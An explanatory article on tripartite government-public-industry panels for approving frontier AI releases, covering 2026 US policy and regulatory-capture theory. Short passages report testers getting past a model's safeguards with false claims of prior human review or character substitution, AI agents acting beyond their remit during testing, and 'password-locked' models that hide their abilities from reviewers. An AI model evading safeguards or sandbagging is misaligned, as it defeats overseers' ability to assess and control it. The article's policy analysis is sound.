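# Tripartite review panels for approving high-risk frontier AI deployments

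## What a tripartite review panel is, and who decides on AI releases now

A tripartite review panel is a body on which government, the public and industry each hold seats, and which decides or advises whether a risky product may reach its users. The word "tripartite" is most common in labour relations, where the International Labour Organization has seated governments, employers and workers together since 1919. Governments have also tried panels of this kind, or similar ones, in medicine, genetic engineering, workplace safety, finance and oil. For artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is roughly that a company would bring a powerful new model to the panel before releasing it. The panel would examine that one model, then approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions.

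### What makes a body a tripartite panel

The panel has members from government, the public and industry, and each group is called a *side*. The public members are unusual, because they speak for the people the product affects and have no stake in the firms or the agency. The panel reviews individual models from particular companies instead of writing rules for the whole industry. Its decision on release may be binding on the developer, or it may be advice that an agency or a minister can set aside.

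Several more familiar bodies resemble tripartite panels but lack at least one of these features. Members of an expert committee are chosen for their knowledge and don't represent any group, although the line can blur. American drug advisory committees, for example, consist mostly of specialists but also have a consumer seat and an industry seat. In a public consultation, anyone may send in comments, but officials alone decide.

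A company's board can stop a release, but its directors owe their duties to the company. This includes the directors corporate law calls independent, which roughly means that they have no other ties to the business. Third-party auditors come from outside the company, but they usually check whether its controls work as the company describes them. A company can therefore pass an audit and still release a model that the people affected would have refused.

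### Frontier models, high-risk deployment and capture

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Only a handful of companies do. A model can stop being a frontier model when better ones are released, which makes the definition awkward for regulators. They need a threshold that developers can use to determine in advance whether a model must be reviewed.

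Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the developer's own company. The meaning of "high-risk" is less settled. People use the term for several worries, including what a model can help a malicious user do, such as break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and who gets access to it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considered both in June 2026 when deciding who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find software vulnerabilities. It gave roughly 150 more organisations access but held back wider release until it had stronger safeguards, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

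The remaining worry concerns what the system does without anyone asking for it. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, described a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026. This happened during testing. A review of public releases alone could miss incidents of that sort. (European law uses "high-risk" in yet another way, mainly for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring and credit.)

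Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator who depends on the firms for information, trained staff and perhaps a next job can come to see things as they do. In AI, this dependence is high from the start. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway also noted that most of the researchers able to evaluate a frontier system work for the companies building one. A tripartite panel is directly exposed to capture because it gives the regulated firms seats on the body that reviews their products.

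### Who decides now

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly reported tripartite panel with power over frontier releases in any country. The closest reported plan dates from May 2026, when the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group of industry executives and government officials to develop options for vetting new models before release. The report mentioned only those two sides and no public members. Hatheway objected that a group designed together with the companies under review could not be independent. Other proposals include a standards body put forward by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

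In the United States, the developer decides when to release a model. The federal government has some ways to examine the model first, and it has shown that it can intervene by force.

The longest-running of these arrangements is testing by agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. They renegotiated those agreements in May 2026, and Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

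This is pre-release review, in which outsiders examine a model before its deployment to customers or the public. Developers sometimes give testers versions with reduced safeguards so that they can see the model's underlying capabilities, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In earlier work with Anthropic, testers found that they could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had already taken place, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses. The testing has therefore changed products, but it is unclear whether it has ever changed a decision to release. SecureWorld proposed judging the centre on whether it changes release decisions rather than on the number of assessments it carries out.

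CAISI has no power to block anything, and Congress has not given it permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become its director, but lost the post after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. This suggests that review panel members could be removed over past ties to a company even after giving up their financial interest in it, which is what conflict-of-interest rules normally require.

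### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has one section on frontier models. Under that section, federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, consults other officials and determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen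 the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under its final clause, the section cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a three-day review would satisfy it. The period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology would appear to fall outside the designation.

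The administration had considered going further. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to drug approval. An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government up to 90 days, according to TechTarget. Trump called off a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

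The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three possible gaps in voluntary review: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Major developers may take part anyway. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that "what starts as voluntary often becomes a market expectation", especially for firms that sell to government. Another security executive, Trevor Horwitz, added that large developers can handle a review more easily than small ones. If both are right, the biggest companies will take part without a law requiring it, and reviews will burden smaller companies most.

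The administration has kept the framework confidential, so it is hard to say how the review works in practice. Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August 2026. CBS News reported that neither they nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. What the public knows about participation comes from the participants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition from left and right called for publication that month, and open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that other companies received. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto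 AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. There has been no report of its publication since.

Some secrecy is defensible. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that the tests themselves can stay classified, but objected to keeping the threshold for review secret. She pointed out that American export rules have for decades stated openly which products need a licence, for example by the bit length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods to itself. The comparison is slightly imperfect, since anyone can read a key length off a product and hacking ability only shows up in tests. But De Mooy also suggested a public screen based on computing power, which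 a developer could check in advance. Such a screen would catch some harmless models, but it would at least tell companies whether their models needed review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised a different problem, which is that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, and nobody outside can catch an error. It proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors, because their contracts keep them from depending on developers' money, and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Those changes would improve the technical judgement, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, without public representation.

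### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing, his administration directed Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it concluded that it could not comply otherwise, and it said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

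*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what led to it. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, and about a day later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. It is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's finding.

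On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. Access began to return the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order had said that nobody would need approval.

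OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The legal basis for the June order remains in dispute. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. But a foreign user who queries a model on an American server never receives the software, and whether the act covers such use is unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond every statute that might support it.

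People who oppose a new review agency usually say that industry would capture it. Rasser argued from the affair that having no agency is worse, because then "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes", which he called the very definition of capture. That stretches the term. A government that shuts down one company's product on the word of another has been hasty, but it has served an industry interest only if the second company stood to gain, and Rasser did not claim to know Amazon's motives. His narrower point is stronger. Without a set procedure, there was no public account of who had checked the claim or how, yet two widely used models were unavailable for 18 days.

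European Union law is more explicit. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

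On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* does not list Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, among the signers. The companies promised to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.

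Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents that developers had recently disclosed. But his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation against room for innovation. The signers wrote that it might make sense to codify the steps in law over time.

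The accord had no public timetable for two months. On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the companies and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies only "will aim to" have them meet by the same date to review compliance. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, in *EUA*.

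A company that kept all these promises on time would have better controls than before and an outside auditor checking them. But it would still decide alone whether to release a model, since the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The public would learn the findings only if the company or the government chose to share them.

The task force behind the December meeting is the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), which Trump set up on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the federal personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its duties include coordinating the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure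 providers and AI companies, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). These groups may be heard, but none of them is among the task force's leaders, so the arrangement is closer to a consultation than to a panel, in the terms used above.

RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the force adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models and accountability for them. According to MeriTalk, Clayton has said that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and the force is considering whether to require developers to report incidents. Mandatory reporting would be a change from the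 accord, though it deals with harm that has already happened. The force has 120 days from its creation to recommend what the federal government's role should be, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' last deadline under the accord.

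## The case for giving the public side a share of power

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then in a book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), that public interest groups should have more power than consultation gives them. The book starts from the idea that an agency gets better results when it cooperates with the firms it regulates. But the closeness that makes cooperation possible also makes capture likely, and the usual protections against capture destroy the cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that a public interest group should join the agency and the firm as a third participant with powers of its own.

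The argument is about agencies that enforce existing laws, such as pollution limits, not panels that approve products. Only some of it carries over easily to a panel.

### Why cooperation helps

Ayres and Braithwaite built on a model by the political scientist John Scholz. In it, a firm can comply with the spirit of a pollution law or evade it, and the agency can be flexible about technical violations or insist on every rule. The table gives Scholz's figures for the sulphur removed from the air and the cost to the firm each year.

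| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves money by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict whatever the firm does. They end up with 75 tons and a $3 million bill, which is worse for both than cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides expect to keep meeting, each can cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate when the other stops. Cooperation can then last if both care enough about their future dealings.

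Aviation offers some support for this premise. Since 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of sanctions. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, cited an estimate of about 900,000 reports, which gave the agency information it could not get any other way. Fatal accidents on commercial flights have become much rarer since the 1960s. Reiss did not credit the programme with the decline, because many other things changed over the same period.

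In the model, firms break rules because they calculate that it pays. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that firms also break rules out of ignorance, poor management or disagreement with the law. They thought cooperation would help in those cases too, since an agency can advise a badly run firm only if the firm is honest about what went wrong.

### Why cooperation also breeds capture

An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, and less likely to prosecute them, under four conditions: the agency regulated few firms, it dealt with a single industry, the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and many inspectors had come from the industry. This could be successful cooperation or capture, and Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the same conditions encourage both. A regulator of frontier AI would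 meet most of these conditions from the start.

Repeated contact also makes outright corruption easier. An official can collect bribes repeatedly, and both parties have time to find out whether they can trust each other. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this to police corruption, which is more common in squads that deal with illegal gambling or prostitution than among detectives who investigate burglaries. Officers in those squads meet the same lawbreakers year after year.

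The FAA shows how closeness between a regulator and a company can go wrong. In 2007, many Southwest Airlines planes turned out to violate a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. According to Reiss, an FAA inspector had apparently warned of cracks as early as 2003, but nothing happened because a senior inspector was close to the airline's management. Agency staff also told Southwest about inspections in advance.

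Reiss concluded that "capture" is an unhelpful word because it condemns a close relationship between a regulator and a firm before anyone has looked at the results. In her view, capture differs from collaboration only in degree or in outcome. She is right that closeness alone proves little, but a regulator can't wait for the outcome before deciding whether the relationship is healthy. One reason to add a public group is that it can check the relationship from outside while it is going on.

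### Why the usual protections have a cost

Agencies often rotate inspectors so they don't become too friendly with particular firms. Governments may also give one agency several industries to regulate, or write detailed rules that leave officials little room for favours. Ayres and Braithwaite objected that the first two measures remove the repeated meetings on which cooperation depends. Detailed rules also stop officials from accepting a cheaper or better solution that their drafters didn't foresee.

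This premise is probably overstated. An inspector who stays for three years still meets the same firm many times, so rotation weakens the incentive to cooperate but doesn't remove it.

A legal argument also supports keeping officials' discretion narrow. If officials can be lenient with one firm and strict with another, they may treat similar cases differently, and outsiders may not be able to tell why. Scott reported this objection in *The regulatory state and beyond* and answered that regulators can publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them. That is a good answer where publication is possible, but the US government has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models.

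### What the public group would get

Under Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, the public group would see all the information the agency has, join negotiations between the agency and the firm, and have the same right as the agency to sue or prosecute the firm.

The right to sue gives a public interest group more power than an ordinary panel seat would. If the agency lets a firm off, the group can take the firm to court itself. A public member who is outvoted on a panel cannot do that unless the law separately allows it. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups to sue rarely, because lawsuits are expensive and come after the main decisions. But they thought that without the threat of a lawsuit, the agency and the firm would have little reason to take the group seriously in negotiations.

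Their second argument was about democracy. If the agency asks for what the law requires and the firm bargains for less, any compromise will fall short of the law. A public group that asks for more than the law requires will usually pull the result back towards the legal standard. They reckoned the group would make matters worse only if it had as much power as the firm and its demands were more than twice as far above the legal standard as the firm's were below it.

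This argument depends on a legal standard, and American law has none for how safe a frontier model must be before release. A panel would therefore have to work out the standard while applying it to particular models. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simplest version of their model, with one public group taking part, for laws that a legislature had already settled, and they said this version would be too narrow a basis for making rules. Their work therefore supports having a public side on an AI panel, but gives less support to letting one organisation speak for the whole public.

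### Why they thought some capture was desirable

In the table above, a strict agency makes a firm that is already complying cut another 25 tons of sulphur, which costs the firm an extra $2 million. An official who cares only about sulphur will insist on the cut, and the firm then has no reason to cooperate next time. An official who gives some weight to the firm's costs may not insist, and both sides are then better off in the long run. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "efficient capture", because the official has partly adopted the firm's point of view and the result is good for society.

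They expressed the idea with a number, α, for the weight that the official gives to the firm's interests:

official's payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × public's payoff

α is the weight the official gives the firm's interests, from 0, where she ignores them, to 1, where she considers only them. At one half, she weighs the firm's interests and the public's equally and, under the model's assumptions, has no reason to exploit a firm that cooperates.

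Too much sympathy for a firm leads a regulator to tolerate its cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite called it "inefficient capture" when a firm that used to cooperate starts to evade the law and the regulator lets it. In "zero-sum capture", a regulator that has been fighting an evasive firm gives up. The term "zero-sum" is slightly misleading, since they expected the public to lose more than the firm gained in many such cases.

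The same sympathy can produce both good and bad capture. With Scholz's figures, strictness brings 25 more tons and costs the firm $2 million more whether the firm complies or evades, so an official who weighed only the case in front of her would treat honest firms and cheats alike. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that sympathy alone would not reliably separate good capture from bad, so they relied on a professional culture in which colleagues disapprove both of unreasonable officials and of those who sell out. They wanted public groups to belong to the same culture.

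So a public member of an AI panel can take a developer's costs seriously without being captured. A better test of capture is whether that member would still vote against a developer that had misled the panel.

### The price of a lenient decision

An invented example shows how a public group could make harmful capture unprofitable. Lenient treatment is worth 100 to a firm, and the official in charge would grant it for 60. That price could be a bribe, or the cost of lobbying or of building a friendship over several years. The firm would gain 40, so a deal is possible.

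If a public group can also enforce the law on its own, the firm needs both the regulator and the group to be lenient. If each costs 60 to win over, the firm would have to spend 120 to gain 100, so it gives up. But if the group costs only 20, the total is 80 and the deal goes ahead. The group prevents the deal only if winning it over costs more than the 40 that the firm would otherwise have kept. A public member who is cheap to win over therefore adds little protection, even if the panel looks balanced.

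The example assumes the firm needs everyone's agreement. Ayres and Braithwaite could assume this because each of their groups had the power to enforce the law alone. On a panel that decides by majority, the firm could ignore the member who is hardest to sway and win over the others.

It also assumes that the value of an early release and the price of winning over each overseer are fixed. If an early release were worth 1,000 to a developer, having to win over two overseers at 60 each would hardly deter it. Winning over both may also cost less than the sum of their prices, since one well-funded publicity campaign could persuade the official and the public group together.

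Some omissions favour the public. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that some activists cannot be bribed, and asked what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

A firm can capture other officials without paying them, because they like a quiet working life or already believe that what is good for the company is good for the country. A public group can still help with officials who want a quiet life, because giving in to the firm won't get them one if it means a fight with the group.

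### Who watches the public group

A firm may try to capture the public group as well. Appointing someone to watch the group doesn't solve the problem, because that person needs watching too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's position *contestable*, meaning that rivals can take it. They borrowed the idea from economics. A company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if it fears that high prices would attract one.

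Rival organisations would compete for the seat, and people within each organisation would compete to represent it. If a firm bought off every existing group, angry members would have a reason to start a new one. In principle, then, the firm would always have another group to buy off. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that few real markets work this way.

Their practical example was the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which Braithwaite headed in the early 1980s. It could send representatives to the committees that wrote the country's product standards but, according to *Tripartism*, had the resources for only about 50 at a time. It sometimes turned down a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew that it might take the seat up later. The political scientist Ross Cheit held instead that what matters is who actually takes part, not who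 could have. His view seems more convincing for frontier AI, where a group that has not followed the technical work would find it hard to step in at short notice.

The article also discussed who should choose the group. Political parties could say in their election programmes which organisations they would seat. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher to give to an organisation, and the organisation with the most vouchers would get the seat.

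Contestability depends on openness, however representatives are chosen. Members cannot replace a representative for agreeing to a bad deal if they never hear about it. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because some of the evidence about dangerous capabilities will be classified or commercially sensitive.

Openness can also discourage firms from being frank. Airlines made more use of the aviation programme that Reiss praised after the FAA promised in 2001 not to use voluntary reports for punishment or release them to outsiders under freedom of information law. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the public group to see everything the agency sees, but they acknowledged that a third party might sometimes make the other two less willing to talk. Letting public members see confidential reports but not pass them on may be a workable compromise. It would preserve some of the frankness but make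 it harder for the members' constituents to hold them to account.

### Zealous groups and weak groups

Companies worry that a public group would reject reasonable agreements to look tough. Ayres and Braithwaite called this the major concern, but argued that groups behave this way mainly because agencies shut them out. A group that can't tell whether a firm is complying does best to attack it every time, and a leader who can't deliver practical results has to offer supporters symbolic victories. With information and a seat, the group could get results by cooperating.

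The evidence they had was mixed. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and poor enforcement may have led workers to complain.

Joseph Rees's study of joint safety committees in American workplaces found that workers and managers solved most routine problems together without much argument. In serious conflicts, however, managers sometimes announced what would happen, and the workers gave way. From this and similar studies, Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that weakness is a more common problem than zealotry.

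Their remedy was public money for lawyers and technical advisers. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, later proposed that countries with weak governments could pay private groups a fee for each successful prosecution. Fees would make a group less dependent on donations, but would also give it a financial reason to prefer prosecution to agreement.

### Whether interest groups can speak for the public

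*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a review of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argued that they did not take the "subtle and multifarious influences" of interest groups seriously enough. It concluded that their proposals were unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

The book partly answers this objection, because Ayres and Braithwaite did not claim that public groups are disinterested. They were willing to use trade unions, and even to have an association of car rental companies press for better-made cars. They wanted such groups to challenge the firm's and the agency's claims about the public interest, and rival groups to challenge those groups in turn. They also recognised that a group's leader might really be working for a political party or building a career. Rivalry between groups is a reasonable answer to open self-interest. It is less convincing when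 all the groups have the same donors or professional background, because none of them will notice the bias they share.

The public side can also ally with one of the other two sides. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the Australian car industry, where unions and employers together secured high tariffs at the expense of consumers. They did not expect that giving consumers a seat on the car industry authority would change this.

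The R Street Institute, an American think tank, has raised a similar concern about AI safety. It drew on the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named for the bootleggers who profited from bans on selling alcohol and the Baptists who supported the bans on moral grounds. Sincere safety advocates and large developers might likewise both support strict regulation, with the developers hoping to keep out smaller competitors. The bargaining example doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the firm wants leniency and must give something in return for it. Here the firm wants strictness, and the public group supports it without getting anything in return. A rival public group that speaks for users or small developers could object if it had a seat or could at least see the proposed conditions.

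Seidenfeld, in *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*, accepted that stakeholder bargaining can work, but only under narrow conditions. The issues should be local, and the groups should share some interests and be willing to cooperate. Their representatives should answer to the people they speak for, and the mainstream groups should be able to exclude fringe groups that would rather wreck the process.

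He tested this against three American programmes: negotiated rulemaking, citizen lawsuits against firms that break rules, and Project XL, an experiment by the Environmental Protection Agency. He found that none was truly collaborative, though others had praised all three. By his definition, a collaborative process includes every significantly affected interest, and its participants look for real consensus instead of using the talks to gain an advantage elsewhere.

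Frontier AI fails the first condition badly, since a released model can affect people all over the world. Reviewing one model at a time is closer to Seidenfeld's recommendation to experiment at one facility after another. But a national campaign group might still treat each review as part of a larger political fight.

His last condition appears to conflict with contestability, which requires that outsiders be able to challenge whoever holds the seat. The two are compatible if rivals compete for the seat between reviews and only the holder takes part in each review. Someone would still have to decide which challengers count as fringe groups, and it should not be the companies under review.

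Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and said that it was not ready to put into practice. They hoped that public groups might become "credible watchdogs" but did not expect them to be equal partners with government and industry. Braithwaite has since put the point more strongly on his website, writing that regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power". He also lists later research there, including a systematic review of what deters corporate crime, as evidence that responsive regulation works. Responsive regulation is the broader theory, in which agencies start with persuasion and move on to harsher sanctions only when it fails. An agency can do this without giving a public group any power, so the broader theory's success is weak evidence for a public seat.

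### The argument in recent work on AI

Some recent work on AI shares Ayres and Braithwaite's diagnosis. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about what capture of AI policy would look like, and reported that industry already had extensive influence over American discussions of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argued that regulation tends to drift towards what concentrated industries want, because they have more resources than the public and care more about each decision. It cited Thomas Metcalf, who thought AI especially prone to capture because innovation is fast, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated.

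*Law Proofing the Future* used this imbalance to warn lawmakers who are in a hurry to regulate. Ayres and Braithwaite began from the same imbalance and recommended organising the public to push back. The two positions are partly compatible. A legislature that expects capture could regulate less, or regulate and pay for an organised public side. The better choice depends on how dangerous it thinks unreviewed models are.

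*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) comes closer to the remedy. It suggested research on using third parties as "surrogate regulators" for AI, alongside the state and companies' self-regulation. Whichever was most effective in a given case could apply the pressure, and official regulators would save resources. Surrogates could help a government that is short of AI specialists, but saving the regulator work is a different aim from checking the regulator. A testing company hired to evaluate models would count as a surrogate, but without the right to challenge the agency's decision, it would lack the power that Ayres and Braithwaite most wanted the public side to have.

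## Deciding what the panel reviews and how binding its decision is

Panel members have little influence if the most dangerous models never come before them, or if an agency can ignore their decisions. The rules that set up a panel therefore have to specify which models need review and at what stage, what the panel may decide, how long it may take, and whether the developer must obey.

Several published schemes for AI have worked through these choices. The most detailed, *Certified Safe* (2024), adapts the FAA's procedure for approving new types of aircraft. It is a form of approval regulation, in which a company cannot sell a product, and sometimes cannot develop it, until a regulator agrees that tests have shown it to be safe. A board of government officials and independent machine-learning experts would make the decisions. The board would not be tripartite, because neither the public nor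 industry would have seats, but a tripartite panel could use most of the procedure.

### What triggers a review

The most common proposal is to review models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Certified Safe* would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting rules, and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

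A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and the hardware is too expensive to hide easily. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that a compute threshold affects only the few companies that can afford such training runs, and he expected each company to carry out one or two a year. A panel might now have more to do, since OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 and Astra within a few months of each other in 2026.

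But compute is only a rough guide to danger. De Mooy pointed out that a developer can plan a training run to fall just under the compute threshold, or give a model new abilities without crossing it through further training that uses little compute.

The threshold also goes out of date, and it is hard to say whether to raise or lower it. Belfield expected it to rise. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and he thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030, which is 2,000 times the threshold. If training runs grow that much, a fixed threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models. But training methods also improve, so a given ability takes less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *Certified Safe* notes that a model one-fortieth the size of Gopher, the best model of 2021, outperformed it on a standard test two years later. A legislature that wrote a number into law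 would probably have to change it often, so it makes more sense to let the agency or the panel update it.

A panel could instead review models according to their test results, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified cyber benchmark. This is more direct, because it covers a small model that is good at hacking and exempts a large harmless one. But Belfield noted that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Test results can also be misleading. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it performs like a weaker one until someone enters the password. A company that wanted to avoid review could do this, or could test its model less thoroughly.

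A third approach selects systems for review by type of use. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by Verma, Salha and other student fellows at Dartmouth College, sorts AI systems into three tiers by how much harm a mistake could do. Systems for medical diagnosis, predictive policing or autonomous weapons would go before a review board. Hiring and credit-scoring tools would need audits, and consumer chatbots would mostly have to meet transparency rules.

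That works for products with a known purpose but poorly for frontier models. A general chatbot would fall in the lowest tier even if the model behind it were excellent at breaking into computer networks. The developer also cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

The sensible course is to require every developer above a compute threshold to notify the panel, then use test results to determine which models get a full review. De Mooy recommended something similar, with further checks on how a company releases a model and how many people it reaches. *Certified Safe* would also let the regulator require review of a model below the threshold if its design was unusual. This would close some loopholes, but developers would lose some certainty about whether they need approval.

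### Which acts count as deployment

Public release clearly falls under the panel's review, but limited access is harder to classify. A company that gives a model to a few vetted customers can watch them closely, and security teams may need early access to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But if limited access needs no approval, a developer can keep adding customers until the release is effectively public. The choice of customers also matters. In the summer of 2026, the government selected early users without publishing its criteria, which De Mooy called industrial policy without accountability.

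*Certified Safe* proposes approving a model for a particular setting. The developer would receive a document listing the conditions under which it may deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. A company with approval for 100 hospitals would have to apply again before offering the same model to everyone. A panel could then review limited access quickly and spend longer on the wider release.

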